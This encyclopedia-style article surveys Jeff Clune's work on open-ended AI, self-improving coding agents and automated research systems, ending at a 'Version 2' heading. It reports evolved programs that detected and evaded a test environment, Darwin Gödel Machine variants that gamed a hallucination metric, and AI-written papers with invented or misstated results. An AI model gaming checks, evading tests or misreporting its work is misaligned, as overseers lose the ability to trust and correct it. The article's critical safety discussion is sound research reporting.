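# Jeff Clune: research on open-ended AI and public positions on AI risk

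## The proposal that AI should design AI, 2019 to 2022

Jeff Clune is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. He works on algorithms that continually generate new problems and solutions. He argues that such algorithms may produce general AI, which he defines roughly as AI at least as smart as humans, before engineers build it by hand. He has warned publicly about extreme risks from AI. In January 2026 he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to build self-improving AI.

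Clune developed his main ideas before he joined UBC. According to *Jeff Clune CV*, he taught at the University of Wyoming from 2013 to 2019 and, for the last three of those years, also worked at Uber AI Labs as a founding member. He led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022, and joined UBC in 2021 and Vector in 2022. He and his colleagues wrote the programme's founding papers at Wyoming and Uber. The last of them came out in 2020, after he had moved to OpenAI, but the work was done at Uber. OpenAI liked the programme enough to hire most of his Uber team a few months after him, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven reported in *Getting AI to create itself* (2021).

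### Open-endedness and quality diversity

An open-ended process keeps producing new and increasingly complex things without a fixed final goal. Biological evolution is the standard example, in which each species makes room for others. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), the paper that sets out Clune's programme, gives the example of gazelles, which create a niche for cheetahs, which in turn create one for the microorganisms that live inside them. This process produced human intelligence, although nothing in it aimed at intelligence. In an interview for a Vector Institute profile, *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune's quest to create open-ended AI systems* (Gormely, 2022), Clune asked whether people could recreate such a process inside a computer.

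To argue for giving up the goal, Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two long-time collaborators. Suppose an experimenter starts with bacteria and breeds whichever ones do best on an IQ test. They all score zero, and the test gives no guidance until something with roughly a child's intelligence exists. A score can also mislead. In his MIT talk *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, Clune (2023) showed a maze in which a program that rewards getting closer to the exit produces agents that bang into the same wall forever, while a program that rewards visiting new places solves the maze easily. His favourite historical example is the microwave oven, which came from radar research and which no amount of funding for faster, less smoky stoves would have produced. Researchers in this field call such intermediate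 results stepping stones.

Searching for novelty alone turns up many solutions that are new but no good. Quality diversity is a family of search methods that collect many different good solutions instead of one best solution. Clune and Jean-Baptiste Mouret invented the best-known of these methods, MAP-Elites. The experimenter picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few traits in which variety would be interesting, such as height and weight. These traits form a grid. The program makes a random robot, measures it and puts it in the matching cell. It then repeatedly picks a robot from the grid, makes a slightly altered copy, measures the copy and finds the matching cell. If that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the program puts the copy there.

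The grid is an archive of earlier solutions, from which the search picks its next starting points. A change to a short, heavy robot may yield the best tall, light one, and the search then continues from there. Clune calls this goal switching. When he traced the ancestry of the final winners, he found long detours across the grid that nobody would have planned.

The archive can also be useful in itself. In a 2015 *Nature* paper, Clune, Mouret and two colleagues used MAP-Elites in simulation to collect about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. They then damaged the real robot and had it try gaits from the archive. A poor result also counted against similar gaits, so a few trials could rule out whole families of them. In the run that Clune showed at MIT, the robot found a limping gait that was close to its original speed after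 24 seconds of testing.

### The case for AI-generating algorithms

The 2019 paper applies these ideas to AI research itself. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is Clune's term for an algorithm that starts simple and produces ever more capable AI by itself. He contrasted it with the "manual" path, which he thought almost everyone in machine learning was following without saying so. On the manual path, researchers discover dozens of parts of intelligence, such as convolution, attention, memory modules and better optimisers, one paper at a time. Clune thought putting the parts together would be far harder than the field admitted. A module that works well with some modules may fail with others, and an engineer who has to debug hundreds of interacting black boxes may never find the faulty one. The successful combinations he knew of joined something like six to thirteen parts. He also doubted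 that small teams with a few papers to publish each year could carry out a project that might need to be on the scale of the Apollo programme.

In an AI-GA, a search process would find the parts and their arrangement. Clune supports this approach with the history of machine learning, in which learned components have tended to replace hand-designed ones. Computer vision researchers first programmed whole systems by hand, then designed only the features, such as edge and texture detectors, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From around 2012 they had enough data and computing power to train entire systems, which performed better. Speech recognition and translation followed the same pattern. By 2019 automatic search had also produced network designs that beat human designs on ImageNet, a heavily contested image-recognition benchmark. Clune expected the trend to extend to the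 learning algorithms themselves. He added that evolution had already produced general intelligence with a very simple algorithm, so this is the only approach known to be capable of it.

Neither argument fully supports Clune's conclusion. Researchers in vision and speech had a score to train against, but Clune himself thought that no usable score existed for general intelligence. The historical trend is therefore better evidence that search will find good components than that it will find a whole mind. Evolution is a single success, which doesn't show how much luck and computation another would take.

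Clune divided the research into three "pillars". Two are forms of meta-learning, which optimises the learning method or the network design as well as the solution to a single task. One, meta-learning architectures, uses a search program to try different wirings for a neural network and keep those that learn best. The other, meta-learning the learning algorithms, uses two nested loops. The inner loop learns a task, and the outer loop adjusts the learner so that it learns the next task faster. The outer loop may look for starting weights from which ordinary training makes quick progress, or it may train a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next, until that activity itself works as a learning procedure. Clune's group used meta-learning against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old skills as it acquires new ones, and reached sequences of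 600 tasks.

Clune considered the remaining pillar, the automatic generation of learning environments, the hardest and least studied. Even when the network and the learning method are themselves learned, a person still has to choose what the system practises on. For a modest goal, a program can generate the training material directly. One of the group's systems produced images for training a second network to read handwritten digits. People would not recognise the images as digits, but the second network learned from them four times faster than from real digits.

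For general AI, this approach has the same problem as giving bacteria an IQ test. Clune therefore preferred an open-ended generator that keeps making new challenges. He expected general intelligence to eventually emerge as the solution to some of them. He admitted that he did not know what to reward such a generator for. His best suggestion was to favour environments that are neither too easy nor too hard and in which experience from earlier environments speeds up learning. He also proposed connecting the generator to the Internet to keep its tasks relevant to the real world. From 2023 his group used language models for part of this job.

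One objection to the proposal is the amount of computation it would need. Evolution ran across a whole planet, and Clune called the computation it used "unfathomable". He replied that researchers need only abstract what mattered in evolution, and he predicted that a good abstraction would reduce the computation by orders of magnitude. He also expected available computing power to keep growing exponentially, and cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods able to use more computation tend to do best in the long run. The heavy computation also falls on the outer loop, as evolution was slow and wasteful but produced brains that learn from few examples.

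Clune predicted the savings without estimating how large they would be or how much computation would still be needed. He conceded that the manual path has the advantage while computing power is scarce, and might therefore reach general AI first. On balance, he thought an AI-GA was more likely to come first, with "high uncertainty". In asking for funding, he argued that even a 1 to 5 percent chance of this would justify a corresponding share of resources.

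### POET: a program that sets its own obstacle courses

Clune's group had taken a first step in generating environments a few months earlier. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), with Clune and Stanley as senior authors, presented POET, a program that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains walkers to cross them. Each course has numerical settings for stump height, gap width, stair height, number of stairs and ground roughness. A small neural network controls the walker's hips and knees. The walker earns 130 points per unit of forward movement, minus small penalties for tilting its body and using its motors. The walker loses 100 points if it falls, and the attempt ends. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

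POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. Once a walker scores 200 or more on its course, that course may serve as a parent. The program copies parent courses and changes some of their numbers, for instance making the gaps wider or narrower by 0.4, until it has 512 candidates. It tests a walker on each and throws out courses that are too hard for now (a score below 50) or too easy (a score above 300). It gives priority to the most novel of the rest. The active list, which serves as an archive, holds 20 courses in the main experiments, and the oldest drop out to make room for new ones.

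Meanwhile every walker trains on its own course by a method called evolution strategies. The program makes 512 randomly altered copies of the controller, scores them all and shifts the controller towards the copies that did well. If θ stands for the controller's weights, E for the score on the course and ε₁ to εₙ for random changes scaled by σ, each training step adds

α · (1/nσ) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

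to θ, where α sets the size of the step. From time to time the program also tries the walkers from all the other active courses on each course. If one of them does better than the resident, it takes over.

When Wang and colleagues switched these transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in their hardest category. With transfer on, about half of all rounds of transfer attempts put a better walker in place. In one run, a walker on flat ground had settled into a kneeling shuffle, which was good enough there. At iteration 400, POET produced a version of the course with small stumps and started it off with a copy of the shuffling walker. The copy kept tripping, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced its ancestor. After 3,000 more iterations it scored 349, while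 the old shuffling walker scored 309 with the same amount of training.

They also checked whether simpler methods could solve the courses that POET had invented. To test direct training, they trained new walkers from scratch on three difficult courses, one with gaps, one with rough ground and one with stumps, five times each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 respectively, and solving a course required 230. The walkers learned to move forward and then stand still in front of the first serious obstacle, which kept them from falling.

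The other comparison used a curriculum, a sequence of courses of rising difficulty, which a program generated. The program began with flat ground and raised the obstacle settings at random, step by step, towards those of the target course. It moved the walker to the next course whenever the walker scored 200. This method often solved the easiest of three classes of target but fell short on the two harder ones, where at least two obstacle settings went well beyond those of the standard version of the task. The result is evidence against climbing directly towards the target, but it shows little about how well a curriculum designed by a skilled human teacher would have worked.

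The comparison also favours POET because every target was a course that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that POET is not guaranteed to reach a target chosen in advance. The curriculum was given as much training as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors. This excluded the side branches, and a full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The experiment does establish that detours and transfers led to skills that the same training method did not reach through a curriculum aimed directly at the target.

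POET was open-ended only within narrow limits. Gaps and stumps had a maximum size, the walker's body never changed, and POET could not have invented a door or a game of chess. The group's follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), said the original still struggled to balance creativity and optimisation.

### Early arguments about safety

In the same 2019 paper, Clune called AI-GA research more dangerous than the manual path because its purpose is to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence superior to our own. Progress might look modest until somebody combines the right ingredients with enough computation, and that person might realize what they had done only afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected warning signs, but he did not rule out a sudden jump.

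Researchers would also have less control over the resulting AI's values. If they imitated the competition in nature, they might get an AI prone to violence and deception, since those traits help in a fight for survival. Some groups might do it anyway if they thought it was faster. The AI would probably be harder to understand than one that people had built piece by piece, although Clune allowed that hand-built systems might become so opaque that the difference hardly mattered. Evolution caused untold animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and Clune worried that a digital version might do the same to virtual agents, though he expected many readers to dismiss this concern.

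Clune defended publishing the proposal on the grounds that technology does more good than harm on balance, though this one could be the exception, and that society is better off knowing about the path and its risks. He also doubted that people would leave the fastest route to general AI unexplored. He wrote that very intelligent people had disagreed with him and that the decision had not been easy.

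His reasons justify telling people about AI-GAs better than they justify the paper's other aim, drawing more money and researchers into building them. If the technology is coming anyway, more builders make it arrive sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Clune addressed this only briefly. He judged that the benefits of getting general AI sooner outweigh the risks, and he asked AI-GA researchers to do safety work themselves and stay in constant contact with safety specialists. He had to defend the choice again in 2026, as the co-founder of a company.

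Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, looked more closely at why such systems are hard to control. They describe a tension between creativity and control. People run an open-ended search to get things they did not think of, so they cannot check in advance that those things will be safe. The paper distinguishes what the experimenter wants, what the program rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is close to what the experimenter wants. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is more like a guess about which conditions will be productive. The agents' goals can also differ from what was rewarded. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, but it produced people who want food and sex and who use birth control.

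Ecoffet and colleagues see something good in humans not devoting themselves to having as many descendants as possible, since love, justice and intellectual life exist as a result. Much of AI safety research tries to keep an AI's goals tied to those its designers chose, whereas an open-ended system might be better if it outgrew them. Humans approve of how evolution turned out because they are its product, but anyone who had started evolution in order to get reproduction would have to count birth control as a loss of control.

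A case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the practical difficulty. The paper collects 32 first-hand stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. In many of them, the programs raised their measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Charles Ofria, Clune's former postdoctoral supervisor, wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system pause at every mutation, time the mutant in a separate test environment and delete it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying whenever they received them.

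Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time, so some of them passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing, as it ran, any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. Nobody had given the programs the goal of beating a test, but selection alone led them to evade two rounds of reasonable precautions. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which takes up the 2020 argument, argues more generally that guidance suited to an early stage can stop working as the system changes, so somebody has to keep revising it.

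Jane Wang, a DeepMind researcher who also worked on meta-learning, had a similar reservation in 2021. She told Heaven that open-endedness is by definition unexpected, which she found "both exciting and scary". In the same article, Clune wanted researchers to think about ethics from the start, but he also wanted to "take the shackles off".

Ecoffet and colleagues said they had few confident recommendations. The evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused havoc and failed to reduce the original pest problem. The researchers proposed running experiments on harmless systems before any system could produce general AI. One was to run an open-ended search for a while, split it into several copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. Another was to have a search find as many new behaviours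 as possible without ever trying one that drives a robot into a wall.

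## Agents that invent tasks and rewrite their own code, 2023 to 2026

### A language model as judge

POET could pick new courses by difficulty and novelty because a few numbers described each one. In a richer world, a program can generate endless tasks that are new and learnable but pointless. For example, a household robot could put a cup down one centimetre further to the left each day, and each placement would count as a new task. Researchers had no formula for separating such tasks from ones worth learning.

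In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune gave this judgement to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on broad data, such as a language model. The model's training text contains many human views on what is interesting or worth doing, so it can sort tasks by those standards without anyone having to define them. OMNI looks for tasks that the agent can currently learn, and the foundation model picks out the interesting ones.

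The judge's biases then shape the search. A model trained on human writing will probably favour tasks that people already recognise as worthwhile. Such a model might not have selected radar research as a step towards the microwave oven.

OMNI chose among tasks in environments that people had built. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Maxence Faldor, Zhang, Antoine Cully and Clune had the foundation model write the environments too. The model receives a small batch of related tasks from the archive and proposes a new one. It then writes code for the environment and for a test of whether an agent has done the task. A foundation model compares the new task and its code with the most similar tasks in the archive and judges whether the task is interestingly new.

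This second check exists because the archive grows too large for a model to read at once, and because models are often better at judging an idea than producing one. Faldor and colleagues compare the procedure to research, where people build on a few earlier papers and check the wider literature before publishing.

In principle, writing tasks as code removes the limit that kept POET to obstacles like stumps and gaps, since code can describe a door or a game of chess. The same model also writes both the task and the test for success, so a mistake in the test can reward an agent for the wrong thing.

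Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used invented tasks to examine existing models. One foundation model acts as a scientist, proposing tasks to probe a subject model, which may be the same model, and the results are scored automatically. The method found thousands of abilities, along with surprising failures, in models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In extensive surveys, people's ratings agreed closely with the automatic scores. But the surveys could only cover tasks that the scientist model had proposed, so they give no estimate of how many abilities the search missed. Someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability would need that estimate.

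### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A foundation model becomes an agent when people add code and tools that let it act over many steps. Engineers usually write this code by hand, choosing the prompts and tools and deciding, for instance, whether the model should check its own answers. Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Clune automated this work in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2025). A meta-agent programs a new agent, tests it on a benchmark, adds it to an archive and uses the results to write the next one. The meta-agent never changes, so it does not get better at designing agents.

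In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a program without that limit. His Gödel machine, as summarised in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Nobody managed to build a practical one. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems. For example, a new testing tool might seem certain to help a coding agent, but it may suit one set-up and confuse the agent in another. The researchers therefore tested each change on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof. Clune was a senior author of the paper, a collaboration between his lab and the company Sakana AI.

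The system starts with a single coding agent, which runs on a fixed foundation model and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent agent from the archive. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero.

The parent's foundation model then reads the logs of its test runs and proposes one feature to add. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and adds the feature to its own code, producing a new agent.

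Each new agent first attempts ten benchmark tasks to show that it can still edit code. In the main run, only 51 percent could. The program discards those that fail, since they could neither solve tasks nor modify themselves further. Those that pass go on to a larger set of tasks and enter the archive even if they score worse than their parents.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to carry out changes to existing Python projects, often across several files. Polyglot covers several programming languages and mostly asks for a solution in a single file. They also ran versions of the system with one component removed or changed. These are the percentages of tasks that the best agents solved:

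| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive: always edits the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system needs both self-editing and the archive. The archive made the larger difference. Without it, a bad edit made every later improvement harder, and the score barely moved. When the starting agent made all the edits, in effect applying Automated Design of Agentic Systems to coding, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. On this comparison, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system makes the next improvement, added 11 points.

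The last row of the table supports the argument for stepping stones. In the line of agents that led to the SWE-bench winner, two agents scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A search that always edited the highest-scoring agent so far would probably have abandoned that line.

The changes were sensible engineering. The starting agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. Later agents made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account when making new ones, and had another foundation model pick the best.

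Some of the measured gain on Polyglot was luck. The best agent solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. A drop like that is expected after picking the top scorer from many agents on a small test. The SWE-bench figure may also be a little high, because it comes from at most 200 tasks that the program also used to pick the best agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent still more than doubled the starting agent's score of 14.2 percent.

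Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished agents with other foundation models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5 percent, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent on the same model. Zhang and colleagues take such results as evidence that the improvements are general. The agent from the Polyglot run gives much weaker support, because it had evolved using OpenAI's o3-mini for the test tasks and beat the starting agent by only a little over one percentage point on two Claude models. Each agent was also tested on the other benchmark. The SWE-bench agent doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9 percent, while the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

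*Darwin Gödel Machine* appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, but these scores date from May 2025. Its best agent was then about level with the leading open-source agent whose SWE-bench result the benchmark's team had reproduced, and behind the best closed systems. Sakana AI suggested in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that systems that rewrite their own code could soon outperform hand-designed ones. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred significant fees for using the models.

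The agents also could not retrain the foundation model, change the benchmark or alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. They ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive recorded every change for people to review. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour, but in a separate trial aimed at reducing hallucination, some versions gamed the metric.

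### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent which gets better at the benchmark also gets better at editing its own code. This is plausible for coding benchmarks, because editing an agent is a coding task. Learning to write better poems would not give an agent the same advantage in changing its code.

Even within coding, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Schmidhuber's group, found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. A search that picks parents largely by score can therefore neglect the agents whose descendants would have done best.

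In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the dependence on coding. Jenny Zhang led the project during an internship at Meta, and Clune was one of several co-authors who advised on the method and the manuscript. Zhang and colleagues point out that the earlier system had another fixed part, the procedure that turns test logs into a proposed feature. People had written it for coding, and the agents could not change it.

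A hyperagent combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the task, while the meta agent sees the earlier agents and their results and can rewrite any of the program's code, including its own. It can therefore change how the system looks for improvements as well as how it does the task. The archive and the way of choosing parents are much the same as before.

On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the original system, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full benchmark. The more informative tests were outside coding. In one, the agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, they wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training, for a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agents had to write a new reward function that would get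 the robot's body as high off the ground as possible.

Each method ran five times, and the scores are medians on a scale from 0 to 1. Hyperagents rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on robot rewards. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 on both. In the robot test, most hyperagent runs got the robot to jump, while the older system often only got it to stand tall, even after people had adapted the system to the task.

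The rise in the paper-review score overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues say that part of the early gain came from learning to do so. Always giving the same answer in the right format would score about 0.5 if half the papers had been accepted. A better comparison is the 0.630 scored by the automated reviewer from The AI Scientist, a system for producing research papers that Clune's group and Sakana AI had built. The hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards. Hyperagents had higher medians on both, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the system can do without hand-tailoring, but not whether it can outperform a hand-tailored version.

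Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had learned something general about making improvements. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs and set them to work on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce up to k new task agents, and measured

imp@k = (test score of the best new task agent) − (test score of the starting task agent).

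They chose the best agent on separate validation problems. With k = 50, the original meta agent had a median of 0.0 and the experienced ones 0.630. Pairing the experienced meta agent with the original task agent gave 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100. This is good evidence that the skill was in the meta agent, which makes the edits. The starting agents again failed on the answer format, so some of the 0.630 reflects fixing that.

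According to the logs, some versions of the meta agents built a tracker that recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising. Others kept notes. In one run, the meta agent described generation 55 in its notes as accurate but too harsh on papers, and generation 64 as better balanced. Two generations later, the reviewing agent was accepting 94 percent of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52 percent. The meta agent attributed this to an overcorrection, and its next change was an instruction to reject borderline papers.

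The advantage from earlier experience shrank when the system had more time. After 200 iterations with the meta agent free to keep changing, experienced hyperagents scored 0.640 on mathematics grading and those starting from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience sped up the search at the start, but there is little evidence that it raised the final score. If self-improvement were accelerating, the gap should have widened. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The tasks, foundation models and evaluation method were all fixed, as was the method of choosing parents in the main experiments.

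### First results from Recursive

Recursive, the company Clune co-founded in 2026, applied related ideas to AI research. It published its first technical results on 11 June 2026 in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. Recursive's system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It pursues many lines of research at once and combines promising ones. Before counting an improvement as real, it checks whether random variation or gaming of the metric explains it.

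One benchmark, NanoChat Autoresearch, gives a program five minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU) to train a small language model. The model is scored in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits it needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The previous best solution came from a public project involving dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents. After Recursive removed some minor metric gaming from that solution, it averaged 0.9372 over ten runs, while Recursive's own system reached 0.9109.

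Much of the benchmark's starting code was already well tuned, so Recursive also tried a plain starting point. The system lowered its score from 1.059 to 0.9344, again slightly better than the public project's best. Recursive notes that the underlying models may have already learned the public techniques, so this does not prove that the system rediscovered them. The best solutions combined many changes, and one of the largest gains came from a richer memory for the most recent text.

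The NanoGPT Speedrun measures how fast a program can train a small language model to a set level of quality. The system cut the record by just under 3 percent, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. It also worked on 235 GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chip, from a benchmark called SOL-ExecBench. A score of 1.0 represents the estimated limit of the hardware. The average score rose from 0.699 to 0.754, which closed 18 percent of the gap to that limit.

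These results are new records on problems where many people had already competed. Such problems also suit automated search best. Recursive chose them because they have clear metrics, fast feedback and low random variation, and because it could protect the scoring against gaming. Much of AI research, such as deciding which question is worth a month of work, has none of these advantages. The company compared its results with earlier records, which doesn't show how much of the improvement came from its search method and how much from the foundation models it used.

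It is also uncertain whether the discoveries would help anyone train a large model. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 leading models worked on a version of the NanoGPT task, some for as long as eight days. The company ran the experiment to measure research ability, and said it had no strong conviction that methods from such speedruns scale up or would be used in real training. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the NanoGPT records two months before Recursive published, so its review does not cover Recursive's record. METR found four records that credited an AI agent alongside a human, and called the agents' contributions so far "relatively shallow".

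The June experiments also did not complete a loop of recursive self-improvement. The system improved small language models and GPU kernels, but the company did not report that these made the system itself better at research. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, made a similar distinction in his 2026 talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, between research systems that genuinely improve themselves and short optimisation runs on NanoChat.

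## The AI Scientist and automated research papers, 2024 to 2026

Most research has no clear score like those in Recursive's tests, and usually produces a paper that other researchers judge. The AI Scientist, first released in August 2024, automates machine learning research from the idea to the finished paper. Researchers at Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, built it with a group at the University of Oxford and Clune's group at UBC and the Vector Institute.

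Clune was a senior author of the project's *Nature* paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which lists his contributions as guidance, technical advice and writing. He also oversaw the ethics approval and evaluated papers the system produced. Sakana AI did not pay him.

### The first version

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described a system that starts from a template written by a person, which contains working code for a small experiment, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare, and one or two seed ideas. A language model proposes more ideas one at a time and adds each to an archive, which it reads before proposing the next. Each idea includes an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops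 ideas that look too close to existing work.

For each remaining idea, a coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five rounds of experiments. It takes notes after each round and uses them to plan the next. If the code fails, Aider gets the error message and can retry up to four times. After the experiments, Aider writes the paper section by section from the notes and figures, and the system searches the literature for references. Finally, an automated reviewer scores the paper.

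In the full design, the reviews go back into the archive so that later ideas can build on earlier findings. Lu and colleagues left this step out of their experiments so they could run many projects at once. Their results therefore don't show whether the system's discoveries would accumulate. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune still described this as a future step, imagining whole communities of AI agents building on their own discoveries in an "open-ended process of endless scientific discovery".

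The 2024 experiments covered three areas of machine learning, with about 50 ideas in each. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of four models tested, the system finished 38, 20 and 25 papers in the three areas, costing about $10 to $15 each. The automated reviewer gave them average scores of 3.4 to 4.1, depending on the area, while a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, averages about 6. The highest score in any run was 6. The claim that the system can write papers good enough for a top conference was based on the automated reviewer's scores for the best papers.

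Lu and colleagues closely examined one of the AI Scientist's papers, which proposed a change to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The numbers in the paper's main results table matched the experimental logs, and the change improved some results. But the system named the wrong hardware and described an error that grew from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3 percent improvement. The researchers also doubted the paper's explanation of why the method worked. They compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand the result, and advised people to treat its papers as hints to follow up.

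### Checking the automated reviewer

The first version's reviewer was a language model, GPT-4o, that followed the NeurIPS review guidelines. The team ran it on 500 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and compared its decisions with the conference's. For the *Nature* paper, they rebuilt the reviewer on a newer model, o4-mini. They tested it on papers from 2017 to 2024 and on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training.

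For a human comparison, they used a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees independently reviewed the same submissions. Their main measure was

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts + share of rejected papers that the reviewer rejects).

Random guessing scores about 0.50.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
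|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |
| First automated reviewer, ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 31% | 39% |
| Newer automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |

Both automated reviewers match the human committees on balanced accuracy, but this is a modest standard because the committees often disagreed with each other. The automated reviewers are also more lenient, and the newer one accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. Such mistakes matter most for machine-written papers, many of which are weak.

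The figures for human and automated reviewers come from different conferences, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge in *Nature*. In the 2024 test, the automated reviewer saw accepted papers in their final, revised form and rejected papers as first submitted, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

### An independent test of the first version

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system on the problem of reducing the energy use of recommender systems. They wrote a template around a simple recommendation algorithm, supplied two seed ideas and used GPT-4o.

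The system added ten ideas and labelled all twelve novel, although several were well known. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers. Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median paper cited only five sources.

One seed idea was a method that chooses how many splits of the data to use when testing a model. The system's plan included trials with two, three, four and five splits, but it always used two. It also did not rerun the standard method for comparison. The generated paper then presented the new method as more accurate, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible because the method can only save computation.

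The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed their most serious errors. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten papers written by people, half of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine and accepted one that the conference had rejected. Ten papers are too few to overturn the results of the test on 500, but the result is a reason not to rely on the reviewer's verdict on any single paper.

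The test supports the claim about cost, since each paper cost about $6 in model fees. Each paper also took about three and a half hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate. Writing the template alone took 15 hours, so the system fell short of Sakana AI's promise to automate "the entire research lifecycle".

Beel and colleagues found a rate of failed experiments no worse than the builders had reported. In the builders' own diffusion experiments with GPT-4o, only 17 of the 41 ideas that passed the novelty check got through the experiments. The builders had also warned that the system could invent results. The new evidence about the novelty check, which the builders had left to the language models, is more damaging. Beel and colleagues used only one template and one dataset, so their exact rates may not hold elsewhere. They compared the papers to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate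 student rushing to meet a deadline", but still considered the system a major step towards automated research.

### Version 2

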